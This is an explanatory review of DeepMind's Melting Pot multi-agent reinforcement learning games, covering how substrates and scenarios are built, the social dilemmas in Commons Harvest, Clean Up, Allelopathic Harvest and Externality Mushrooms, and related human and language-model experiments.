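# Which social interactions the Melting Pot games cover, and which they leave out

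## What Melting Pot is and how its games are built

Melting Pot is Google DeepMind's open-source suite of small multi-player computer games for testing how well artificial agents deal with co-players they have never met. The agents are programs that learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try out actions, receive numerical rewards, and gradually shift towards the actions that earned more. When several such programs learn in the same world, each is part of the others' surroundings, and this is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 games, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged it to about 50.

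Agents trained only with one another may do well together but fail with strangers. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In either case, the cars must cope with human drivers and rival fleets. A suite of games can reveal such failures only in the kinds of situations it includes, so the value of a good Melting Pot score depends on which situations its games cover.

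### The parts of a game

A Melting Pot game, or substrate, consists of the map, the objects on it and the rules, without any particular players. Formally, a substrate is a partially observable general-sum Markov game. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state of the world and the players' current actions. "General-sum" means that the players' rewards need not cancel out as they do in chess, so the players may all do well or all make one another worse off. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the world.

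The definition has three sets (states, observations and actions) and three functions that connect them. For example, in *Clean Up*, a game about an apple orchard and a polluted river, the state is the position of every player, apple and patch of dirt at one moment. The observation function turns that state into a separate view for each player. The players then all pick an action at the same time, and the transition function gives the probabilities of the possible next states. The reward function gives each player its own number, such as 1 for picking an apple or 0 for cleaning the river.

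In most of the games, a player sees a window of 11 by 11 cells that turns with the player. The window covers nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, so a player can't see a co-player two cells behind. The agent receives this view as a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels, with 8 by 8 pixels per cell. A few games have a smaller window, such as 5 by 5 cells in one version of rock-paper-scissors. Because one view shows so little, an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) may draw on everything the agent has observed and done so far.

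The basic actions are stepping in four directions and turning left or right, and many games add one or two more. People can also play the games using scripts in Google DeepMind's repository. In *Clean Up*, a person has four keys to move, two to turn, one to fire a beam that knocks out other players and one to fire a beam that cleans the river.

The agents start without knowing the rules, so they must learn by trial and error what an apple is worth or how to clean a river. Leibo and colleagues point out that players therefore lack some of the information their co-players hold, as in poker, but unlike poker players, they also lack common knowledge of the rules. For the published comparisons, the researchers trained each agent for a billion time steps. Most games have around eight players, and the 2021 suite ranges from two to sixteen.

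The designers turn a substrate into a test, called a scenario, by adding a set of bots trained in advance. The agents under test don't encounter these bots until the test begins. The agents are called focal players, and the bots are called background players. Focal players are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the mean of the focal players' total rewards. If three agents join four bots in *Clean Up* and collect 10, 20 and 30 apples, the score is 20, regardless of how many apples the bots collect.

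### Terms from game theory

In a few of the games, the players' interests are wholly opposed or wholly shared. Most of the games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The most studied kind of mixed-motive game is the social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. *Melting Pot*, DeepMind's announcement of the suite (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), gives road traffic as an example. Every car has an incentive to get its own passenger home as fast as possible, but the resulting congestion slows everybody down.

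Paying for street lighting can pose this sort of dilemma. Street lighting is a public good, which means everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay. Suppose ten neighbours can each put a dollar into a lighting fund, and every dollar in the fund buys light worth 20 cents to each of them. If all ten pay, each gets light worth $2 and comes out $1 ahead. A neighbour who pays nothing while the other nine pay comes out $1.80 ahead. Economists call benefiting without paying free riding.

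Her best response, the action that earns her the most given what the others do, is to keep the dollar, because paying it brings her back only 20 cents, however many others pay. If all ten reason this way, the street stays dark. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. No neighbour gains by paying alone, even though all ten would prefer that everybody paid.

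A common-pool resource is a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys, like the fish in a lake. People are tempted to take too much from it, whereas with a public good they are tempted to give too little. Agapiou and colleagues treat the two as different obstacles to cooperation, but other catalogues of the games blur them. MOSAIC's *Melting Pot*, a documentation page for a software platform that offers the suite, lists both *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest* under "Public Goods", although players have to maintain a river in *Clean Up* and leave enough apples on the trees in *Commons Harvest*.

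Some games have several equilibria, and the difficulty is settling on one. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. Each is a convention, meaning a pattern of behaviour that people follow because others do, though other patterns would also work. A newcomer does best to find out the local convention, and many of the visitor-mode scenarios test this.

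Reciprocity means helping others only if they help you. A neighbour who lends out her ladder only as long as she can borrow a drill in return is a conditional cooperator, or reciprocator. She gives the people who deal with her a reason to cooperate, because if they act selfishly today, she won't help them tomorrow. Several of the bots in Melting Pot follow this kind of rule. In one *Clean Up* scenario, a bot cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning.

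### Aims and growth of the suite

In 2021 Leibo and colleagues wanted Melting Pot to cover "the full breadth" of the strategic situations commonly studied in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They included purely competitive games, games of pure common interest, contests between teams and a range of mixed-motive games. They also named some omissions, the largest being communication. Readers can check the coverage by comparing the games with the research the field had published.

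In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues aimed more widely, for a "maximally diverse" set of interdependencies and incentives. They did not measure diversity, and there is no agreed list of all possible interdependencies to measure it against. But they do name the social abilities that they think set human intelligence apart, including persuasion, negotiation, reputation, alliances, teaching, promises, monitoring and the building of institutions. That list is a more demanding standard than the research literature of 2021, and the wording of the newer aim makes it a reasonable one to use.

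Agapiou and colleagues report that the enlarged suite has "over 50" games and over 250 scenarios, but they name and describe 49 games. This figure counts every game with its own learning curve (a graph of agents' scores during training), so an eight-player and a two-player version of the prisoner's dilemma count as two. The same method gives 21 games for the original suite, which matches the published count.

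| Family | What the players do | Games in 2021 | Games in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Collect tokens, then meet in a classic two-person game | 8 | 15 |
| *Collaborative Cooking* | Prepare and deliver soup | 2 | 7 |
| *Chemistry* | Carry molecules to keep reactions going | 2 | 4 |
| *Commons Harvest* | Pick apples that regrow only near other apples | 3 | 3 |
| *Territory* | Claim walls by painting them | 2 | 3 |
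| *Paintball* | Fight in two teams | 2 | 2 |
| *Clean Up* | Pick apples and clean a river | 1 | 1 |
| *Allelopathic Harvest* | Plant and eat coloured berries | 1 | 1 |
| *Predator-Prey* | Hunt, or forage and escape | 0 | 4 |
| *Boat Race*, *Coins*, *Coop Mining*, *Daycare*, *Externality Mushrooms*, *Factory of the Commons*, *Fruit Market*, *Gift Refinements*, *Hidden Agenda* | Various | 0 | 9 |
| Total | | 21 | 49 |

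Of the 28 additional games, 13 belong to families that the first version lacked. The other 15 are the net increase within existing families, mostly from new kitchens and two-player versions of matrix games. The designers also retired a few games. The two original kitchens and a chemistry game called *Branched Chain Reaction* no longer appear under those names. So although the suite more than doubled in size, its range of situations grew by less.

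Little seems to have changed since then. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, which collects the software's release notes, lists *Hidden Agenda*, already one of the 49 games, as new in version 2.1.0. Google DeepMind's repository page still gives "over 50" games and over 256 scenarios. Ecosyste.ms records a code change on 1 August 2025 and does not list the repository as archived, so the project is not formally closed.

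The main technical novelty of version 2.0 was the role, a type of player with its own abilities, observations or rewards. The first version fully supported only games in which all players had the same kind of view and the same set of actions, though their rewards could differ. In the original *Bach or Stravinsky* game, half the players earned more when a pair settled on Bach and the other half when it settled on Stravinsky. Roles also let players differ in what they can perceive and do. In *Daycare*, a parent can reach fruit that a child cannot, while only the child can tell which fruit it likes. The software takes a list of roles, one for each player, and builds a game for that many players. Developers can train agents for every role, but they don't know which combination of roles and bots a scenario will contain.

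### Zapping

In many of the games, a player can fire a short beam that freezes or removes another player. The designers call this zapping, and its effects vary between games. In *Clean Up*, a hit removes the target from the game for 50 time steps. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the player for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score, the value of ten ordinary berries. In *Territory*, two hits remove a player permanently. *Paintball* players cannot hurt their own team-mates, and in *Hidden Agenda* only one player, the impostor, has a freezing beam.

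Agapiou and colleagues write that players in *Allelopathic Harvest* can use the beam to punish others and to compete with them for berries. In *Commons Harvest*, a player can also use it to guard a patch of apples by zapping whoever approaches. The patch is then no longer a shared resource, because that player alone decides how fast to harvest it. The beam has the same effect in each case, whether it hits a free rider or a hard-working rival, so players must infer from the circumstances why someone fired it.

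The beam also gives players a way to influence someone who takes without giving. They have few others, because in most of the games they can neither talk nor make binding agreements. In a group of seven, a player who stops cleaning the river in protest hurts five innocent players along with the culprit, whereas zapping hits only the culprit. But a player who chases free riders is not picking apples, and the whole group shares in any improvement that follows. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and players are tempted to leave it to others. Players can also punish too much. One *Clean Up* scenario begins with bots that eat for 200 steps before they start to clean, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that some agents may become so absorbed in punishing them that their scores suffer.

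Because zapping is an ordinary action, the designers can vary how readily bots use it. For *Commons Harvest*, they trained some bots with a penalty for every zap, and these became pacifists. They trained others alongside co-players that earned a bonus for zapping, and these became quick to zap although they received no bonus themselves. An agent can therefore face either harmless or dangerous bots on the same map.

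Some games use the beam for something other than attacking. In the matrix games it starts an exchange between two players, in *Coop Mining* it extracts ore, and in *Gift Refinements* it gives a present. Players cannot zap each other in *Coins*, *Boat Race*, *Chemistry* or *Collaborative Cooking*, so they can respond to a bad partner only by changing their own play or, in games with more than two players, by working with someone else.

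## Harvesting a shared resource: Commons Harvest

*Commons Harvest* is Melting Pot's main model of a common-pool resource. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, and an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. If players eat every apple in a patch, it stays bare for the rest of the episode (one complete play of the game). Three maps use this rule: *Open*, *Closed* and *Partnership*. A related game, *Factory of the Commons*, replaces the apple patches with a limited supply of raw material.

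### The regrowth rule

The chance that an eaten apple grows back on a given time step depends on how many apples are within a distance of 2, which covers the eight surrounding cells and the four cells two steps away in a straight line. If the chance per step is *p*, it takes an average of 1/*p* steps for the apple to return, provided the number of nearby apples stays the same.

| Apples within distance 2 | Chance of return per step | Average wait | Chance of return within 100 steps |
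|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps | 92% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 39% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | never returns | 0% |

An episode in the 2021 version lasts 1,000 steps, so an eaten apple with a single neighbour takes a whole episode to grow back on average. Thinning a patch therefore reduces later harvests well before the last apple is eaten.

Someone who plays alone has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over. Suppose the patch will yield five apples by the end if she spares it. She can have one apple now or five later, so she waits. If seven people share the patch equally, her share of the five is about 0.7 apples, which is less than the one she could eat now. She gets even that share only if the other six also spare the last apple.

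*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which tested a training method on the *Open* map, describes this fear of others' overharvesting as a second motive for eating quickly, besides the reward itself. The result is the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource although they would all be better off preserving it.

### The laboratory experiment behind the game

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people will inevitably overuse a commons unless an outside authority imposes rules. Field researchers later found many communities that had managed a commons without such an authority, and many that had failed. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes a laboratory experiment on why some communities succeed and others fail. The regrowth rule in *Commons Harvest* goes back to that experiment.

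The experiment had 165 participants in 33 groups of five. Each group shared a computer grid of 29 by 29 cells containing 210 tokens, worth 2 cents each. Participants moved around with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to pick up a token, and tokens renewed faster where more of them remained. A group that grabbed everything at once would collect little more than 210 tokens in a four-minute round. The best plan, keeping the grid half full for most of the round and clearing it just before the end, would bring in about 665.

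Each group played six rounds. In three of them, participants could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, some groups could exchange text messages before the round, some could pay one token to take two from another participant during the round, and some could do both. Groups that started without either option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in their second and third rounds.

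Talking greatly increased harvests. Janssen and colleagues estimate that it added about 92 tokens per group per round. Groups commonly planned to leave all the tokens alone for a set time so they could multiply. Groups that began with three rounds of talking did not earn significantly less once the researchers switched the chat off.

Punishment without talking did not help. Its estimated effect was about 4 tokens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even before subtracting the tokens people lost in fines and fees. People who were fined in these rounds kept behaving like everybody else. Janssen and colleagues suggest that these people could not tell whether the fine was for taking too much, moving too fast or picking in the wrong place. When the group could talk, people who were fined slowed down.

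### Learning agents in the same dilemma

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, replaced the people with agents that each learned separately to maximise their own reward, and replaced the fine with a beam that removed its target from the game for 25 steps. Apples grew back faster than they do in Melting Pot, after 10 steps on average with five or more apples nearby and after 100 steps with one or two.

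A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of agents went through three phases:

- **Naivety.** For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and ate whatever apples they came across. They were too clumsy to do much damage, so apples stayed plentiful.
- **Tragedy.** The agents then became good at finding apples and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
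- **Maturity.** From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents were now shooting one another more and more often, at first only when apples were scarce and later in times of plenty.

The recovery happened because some agents were always out of play, which left fewer to eat the apples, not because the agents showed restraint. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ate all the apples before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) interprets the earlier results the same way and proposes reputation as another route to sustainable harvesting.

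This may explain why force worked for the agents but not for the people. A fined participant stayed on the grid and could keep picking tokens, so the fine protected the resource only if it changed that person's behaviour. The beam removes its target for 25 steps, which protects the apples even if the target learns nothing. A high harvest in *Commons Harvest* can therefore come from agents removing their competitors, so it is weak evidence that they have learned to share.

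Perolat and colleagues also estimated the reward an agent would get from a policy that used the beam and from one that did not. Late in training, using the beam gave an agent more reward whatever the others did, so in equilibrium everyone would use it. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents did not use it, so the agents had escaped one social dilemma by entering another.

### Open, Closed and Partnership

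On the *Open* map, no walls protect the apples, and a patch survives only if everyone who reaches it spares its last apple. The 2021 version had sixteen players. The current one has seven, with four large patches and two small ones, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025).

In both *Open* scenarios, five focal players meet two bots that overharvest. The bots don't zap in one scenario and zap readily in the other. The focal players must avoid taking the last apples in a patch and must zap bots that come too close to one. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024), which placed language-model agents in the game alongside aggressive bots, reaches the same conclusion about how to maximise the group's welfare.

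Selfish learners do poorly on this map. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents directly on the test scenarios to maximise only their own reward, expecting their scores to mark the upper limit of performance. On *Open*, these agents fell short of that limit, and Leibo and colleagues attribute this to their selfishness. Agapiou and colleagues later found that agents trained to maximise the group's average reward did best on *Open* and *Partnership*.

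The *Closed* map puts apples in rooms that one player can defend. A player who keeps everyone else out of a room no longer faces the shared-resource dilemma. She gains by sparing the last apple, as she would if she were playing alone.

Perolat and colleagues observed this change even on a map without rooms. They gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, and that agent learned to patrol a small territory and drive the others away. It kept its territory well stocked and collected more apples than the others, which used up the apples on most of the rest of the map.

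On the *Partnership* map, the apple-growing area has two entrances, so defending it takes two players. Each must rely on the other to guard one entrance and to harvest sparingly. A player that is zapped out never reappears inside, so it must get past a guard to return. In one scenario, the focal player's partner is an unfamiliar bot that keeps to its own side because the designers penalised it during training for crossing the middle of the area. Other bots also harvest sustainably but zap much more readily, and a focal player that joins them has to cope with distrustful partners.

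### Inequality and the score

Exclusion preserves the apples, but it also determines who gets them. Perolat and colleagues compared maps on which twelve agents could all use the beam. Regions with a single entrance led to more inequality than regions with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up when the regions were equally rich, but not when one region had denser apples and therefore faster regrowth.

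Melting Pot's main score, the focal per-capita return, does not reflect how evenly the apples are divided. If two of five focal players hold rooms and collect 100 apples each while the other three collect none, the return is 40. It is also 40 if the five take turns in the rooms and collect 40 apples each. Perolat and colleagues had a separate measure of equality, 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality), which gives 0.4 for the first group and 1 for the second.

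Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that agents could in principle take turns, which would require a lot of trust, but that they have never seen agents learn to do so unprompted. The main score would also give agents no credit for taking turns. Leibo and colleagues propose equality as a secondary measure, but they apply it to the background players. It can show whether newcomers increase inequality among those players, but not how the newcomers share among themselves.

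### Factory of the Commons

In *Factory of the Commons*, three players feed blue cubes into machines to get apples. One kind of machine turns a cube into an apple and a new cube. The other turns a cube into two apples and returns no cube. The supply of cubes is finite, and cubes never grow back. A single cube yields two apples once in the wasteful machine, or one apple per use in the sustainable machine for as long as the episode lasts. From the third use onwards, the sustainable machine is ahead. (Agapiou and colleagues also describe the wasteful machine at one point as taking two cubes for two apples, but the cubes run out in either case.)

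The danger is the same as in *Commons Harvest*, since one player can waste a cube that another saves. But in *Commons Harvest* an apple patch regrows more slowly as it thins, whereas here a cube can keep producing apples at the same rate however few other cubes remain. This makes the game more like managing a recyclable material than a fishery.

The best strategy depends on the other players. A focal player who joins two sustainable bots does best by exploiting their restraint, putting all but one of the remaining cubes through the wasteful machine and then living off the last one. A player who joins two wasteful bots should keep a cube out of their sight. When two focal players face a single wasteful bot, they can grapple it and shove it away from the remaining cubes. As in *Commons Harvest*, players prevent overuse by physically controlling the resource.

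### What real commons have that the games lack

In the apple patches, as in fisheries, pastures and groundwater, future supply depends on what people leave behind. As a real counterpart to the maps with rooms, Perolat and colleagues point to fisheries where fishers have divided the water into territories. Unlike apples, though, fish move around, and fishers must decide where to go without knowing what they will find.

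The larger omissions concern rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, a co-author of the 2010 experiment, studied communities that govern their own commons. She found that the lasting ones tend to have clear boundaries, rules that users help to make, monitoring of who takes what, and graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences). Janssen and colleagues add that users are more likely to organise themselves when they depend on the resource, can meet to discuss problems and can make their own agreements. Janssen notes in *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources* that trust, social norms and reputation also matter.

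*Closed* has the boundaries, but the other elements are weak or missing. Players cannot propose a quota or a closed season, though they might still develop a habit such as never taking the last apple. The lack of quotas may matter less than it seems, because *Introducing Ecological Dynamics into Common-Pool Resource Experiments* (2010) reports that long-lasting commons regulate where, when and how people harvest, rather than how much. But because players cannot talk, they have to discover such a rule by trial and error, and a newcomer has to infer it from what the others do.

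Players can monitor only what they see nearby, and there is no public record of each player's harvest. The only sanction is the beam, which has no built-in warning or lighter penalty for a first offence. Players could reserve repeated zaps for repeat offenders, but they would have to remember who had done what.

Perolat and colleagues concede that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to local officials. They take the recovery in the third phase as a sign that trial and error may sometimes be enough, and note that other organisms manage shared resources without human reasoning. Their results support this only in part, because the agents solved the problem by removing one another from the game. The people in the 2010 experiment got much better harvests by talking, without removing anyone.

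Newer simulations with language models include some of the missing elements. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), simulated fishers who have just taken 49 tons from a lake discuss a joint limit of 40 tons a month. In the fishery game in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), players can send public messages. The game's norms are adapted from a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries and include honest reporting of catches.

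## Paying for a public good: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Externality Mushrooms

In *Commons Harvest*, players preserve the apples by leaving some alone. Restraint is not enough in *Clean Up*, *Allelopathic Harvest* and *Externality Mushrooms*, where someone has to provide a public good by doing work that earns no reward or by giving up a reward.

### Clean Up: the river and the orchard

In Clean Up, seven players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard, and pollution builds up steadily in a river elsewhere on the map. Apples grow more slowly as the pollution spreads, and once it covers 40% of the river, none grow. Players can remove pollution with a cleaning beam, but its range is short, so they have to leave the orchard to use it and can't eat while they clean.

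*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* reports that pollution builds up faster than one player can remove it, so the river gets cleaner only if at least two players work on it at once. Agapiou and colleagues add that apples grow best with two players cleaning. The group therefore needs about two of its seven players to clean at any moment, but everyone would rather be one of the other five. A player may refuse to clean because enough others are already doing it, or because nobody else is and the work would be wasted.

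Hughes, Leibo and colleagues introduced Clean Up as a five-player game in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). They compare public goods problems to maintaining an irrigation system each year. In their version, the river starts each episode too dirty for any apples to grow, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans it.

To check that the game was a social dilemma, they made some agents free riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to cooperate. They then plotted what one more player would earn by cleaning and by free riding, for each number of other cleaners, in a graph called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A player earned more by free riding as long as some others cleaned, but if nobody cleaned, nobody earned anything.

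### Agents with guilt and envy

Ordinary self-interested learners did badly in this game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues therefore changed what the agents were trained to maximise, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 for people who dislike inequality:

*U* = *r* − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

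*r* is the agent's own reward. Both averages are taken over all its co-players, with zero for anyone who doesn't fit the description. The α and β terms are simple models of envy and guilt, respectively. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose one of five players has 10 apples and the other four have 2 each. With only the guilt term, the leader loses 0.4 for being ahead by an average of 8, which leaves 9.6. With only the envy term, each of the others is 8 behind the leader and level with the other three, so each loses 10 for an average gap of 2 and ends up at −8. In the game, rewards arrive at different times, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less over time.

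In *Clean Up*, groups of five agents with the guilt term solved the problem. Two agents consistently cleaned, and the group's total reward rose. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, because an envious agent can fine the players who are ahead of it, but this does not directly make cleaning more attractive. The beam used for fining reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

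In the study's other game, a forerunner of *Commons Harvest*, envy worked better than guilt. Overharvesting could be fined immediately, and a single envious agent was enough to preserve the apples, although the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

The guilt penalty no longer helped when it was delayed. Cleaning is rewarded only much later, when the apples have grown, and the penalty gives the learning algorithm an earlier signal. Agents can therefore fail at *Clean Up* partly because they do not connect cleaning with the later apples, and not only because free riding is rewarded.

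Agents with the guilt term are easy to exploit, and cooperation succeeds only if most of the group has the term. This matters in Melting Pot because some of the bots free ride.

Researchers have since used *Clean Up* to test many other ways of making agents cooperate. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) review several in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Some agents aim for a particular ratio between their own reward and others' rewards, and groups whose members had different target ratios did better than groups whose members shared the same one. Other agents copy how cooperative their co-players are, earn a bonus for influencing them, or make contracts with them. In an evolutionary version, altruistic motives died out when selection depended on an agent's own reward, but could spread when it depended on the group's reward.

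### Nine sets of co-players

Melting Pot has nine test scenarios for *Clean Up*, all on the same map. The last column of the table below gives the behaviour that Agapiou and colleagues recommend.

| Focal players | Bots | What the focal players should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 altruists, which clean whatever others do | Eat, and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| 4 | 3 free riders | Clean simultaneously, then hurry back to eat |
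| 3 | 4 turn-takers, which clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | Clean while the bots eat |
| 3 | 4 turn-takers, which eat first | The same, without getting absorbed in punishing the bots |
| 6 | 1 reciprocator, which cleans while two others do | Have at least two players clean some of the time |
| 6 | 1 reciprocator, which also cleans for the first 200 steps regardless | Clean enough to keep the bot working after that |
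| 6 | 1 reciprocator, which waits for three cleaners | Have at least three players clean some of the time |
| 5 | 2 reciprocators, which wait for three cleaners | The same, although each bot also counts towards the other's three |
| 2 | 5 reciprocators, which wait for three cleaners | Get the bots started, then eat |

A good agent must work out what kind of co-players it has and adjust, since cleaning is a waste of time among the altruists but necessary among the free riders. The turn-takers also test timing. All four switch between cleaning and eating at the same time, so the river goes uncleaned for 200 steps at a time unless the visitors clean it. With the reciprocators, a few players must start working before they have any evidence that the bots will join in.

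The free riders call for a concerted effort. If all four focal players clean at once, apples can grow so fast that the three bots cannot eat them all before the cleaners return. (The instructions for the final scenario contain a slip. Agapiou and colleagues write that at least three focal players must clean to get the bots started, but the scenario has only two.)

The scenario with the altruists rewards agents for living off others' work. Agapiou and colleagues defend this by arguing that the bots rarely eat apples, so the group also earns most if the visitors eat them. But a visitor that did a fair share of the cleaning would lower its group's score.

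None of the purely self-interested agents in the 2022 tests did significantly better on *Clean Up* than agents that acted at random. Only agents trained on the group's average reward did. In the scenario with free riders, even agents trained directly on that scenario did no better than random. Their scores are meant to mark the upper limit, so a high normalised score there may mean very little.

### People and language models in Clean Up

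Hughes, Zhu and colleagues also had 120 people play a version of *Clean Up* in groups of five. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), an earlier account of the study, describes the procedure. Each point was worth half a penny, and each group played seven episodes in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and the screen showed how much each one had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked the same, and participants saw only their own contribution.

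People cleaned considerably more when they were identifiable, and their groups earned more. Being identifiable meant both that people could recognise one another and that they could see everyone's contributions, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. An agent in Melting Pot must infer this information from what it sees in a small window.

The groups mostly took turns cleaning the river, though they could have divided it into territories. They took turns more in the identifiable condition, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to discover than dividing the river. Someone in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river soon notices fewer apples and learns when to take over, but five players wandering around the map are unlikely to end up in five separate territories by chance.

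The researchers also trained agents with a penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a much smaller one for cleaning more. These agents likewise cleaned more when identifiable, which is not very surprising because the penalty depends on knowing how much the others clean, and the researchers scrambled this information in the anonymous condition. The agents also took turns, which is more telling because the penalty did not require it. The designers had already specified that cleaning was what counted as a contribution, so the model still leaves out the important step of learning this.

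In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent language models in an extended version of *Clean Up* where players must discover which tools remove which kinds of waste. Five copies of the same model played five trials on one map. The copies couldn't communicate, but each could keep notes between trials.

The researchers measured how widely the players shared the work by calculating an effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the players' squared shares of the cleaning. If all five players clean equally, the number is 5. If one does 80% of the cleaning and the other four do 5% each, it is about 1.5.

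This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. A fall can mean that players are specialising, which doesn't necessarily hurt the group. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, for example, kept both cleaning and rewards high. But teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials. After a successful trial, some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

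When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, even after noting that one co-player never cleaned. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Yet the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's.

In a similar extension of *Commons Harvest*, the same model stopped leaving apples unpicked once others ate the ones it had left. A willing cleaner can therefore support a group of free riders, while a harvester who holds back only leaves more for them to take. The evidence is limited to three randomly generated set-ups per model. Also, in Melting Pot's own *Clean Up*, a lone cleaner could not keep up with the pollution.

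### Allelopathic Harvest: agreeing on a colour

Allelopathy is the suppression of one kind of plant by another. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, sixteen players share 348 berry plants in three colours. A berry ripens faster when more plants share its colour. Players can eat only ripe berries and can recolour only unripe ones.

On each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the number of plants of its colour. At the start there are 116 plants of each of the three colours, so the probability is 0.00058. If all the berries are unripe, about 0.07 berries of each colour ripen per step, or about 0.2 in total. If all 348 plants had the same colour, the probability would be 0.00174 and about 0.6 berries would ripen per step, three times as many.

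The first few changes add almost no berries. Turning one green plant red at the start adds one ripe berry per 100,000 steps, because red gains barely more than green loses, and an episode lasts only 2,000 steps. Changing the last plant adds about 3.5 berries per 1,000 steps, or about 0.2 for each of the sixteen players. Every player therefore has a reason to eat while others plant. Unlike cleaning the river, planting is mostly finished once the field has a single colour.

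The players also disagree about which colour to choose. By default, eight prefer red and eight prefer green. A berry gives a reward of 2 to a player who prefers its colour and 1 to anyone else. Suppose the players eat every berry as soon as it ripens and share the harvest equally. If the whole field were red from the start, those who prefer red would get about 151 each in an episode and those who prefer green about 76. With the original mixture, each player would get no more than about 42, even if the players divided the berries according to taste. Those who prefer green would therefore do better with an all-red field than with the mixture, and better still with an all-green field. An all-blue field would give every player about 76, so those who prefer red would do worse than with an all-red field and those who prefer green would do no better.

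A player who plants its favourite colour therefore also benefits itself. This gives it a reason to work that a river cleaner lacks, but players with different tastes may undo one another's planting.

The game also gives players a rough clue to who has been planting. Players take on the colour they last planted, and eating a berry may turn them white. However, a white player may have planted earlier, and a coloured one may have eaten since planting without changing colour.

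In one of the three scenarios, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that tend to plant green, and these visitors do best by accepting green. In another, the same kind of visitors join bots that plant red. In the third, fourteen focal players host two bots that may plant the wrong colour, and Agapiou and colleagues expect the hosts to punish them if they do. The scenarios test whether agents can follow a convention they dislike and enforce one of their own.

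### Externality Mushrooms: benefits without a delay

An externality is an effect of someone's choice on people who had no part in making it. In *Externality Mushrooms*, five players choose what to eat:

| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each other player | Time the eater is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | None |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 steps |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 10 steps |

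Each player earns 1 if everyone eats one red mushroom, 2 if everyone eats a green one, and 3 if everyone eats a blue one. But whatever the others eat, a player gets the highest immediate reward from a red one, which also takes no time.

Players can also eat orange mushrooms, which lowers their own reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom on the map with a probability of 0.25. They can do this to punish those who eat red mushrooms, but unlike zapping, it harms everybody who wanted a red mushroom.

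Agapiou and colleagues contrast *Externality Mushrooms* with their other social dilemmas because players feel the effects of each choice immediately. In *Clean Up*, the cleaner works first, the apples grow later, and somebody else may eat them. In *Externality Mushrooms*, eating a blue mushroom rewards the other players at once. An agent should therefore find it easier to learn how its choices affect the group, but it still has to give weight to that effect when it chooses.

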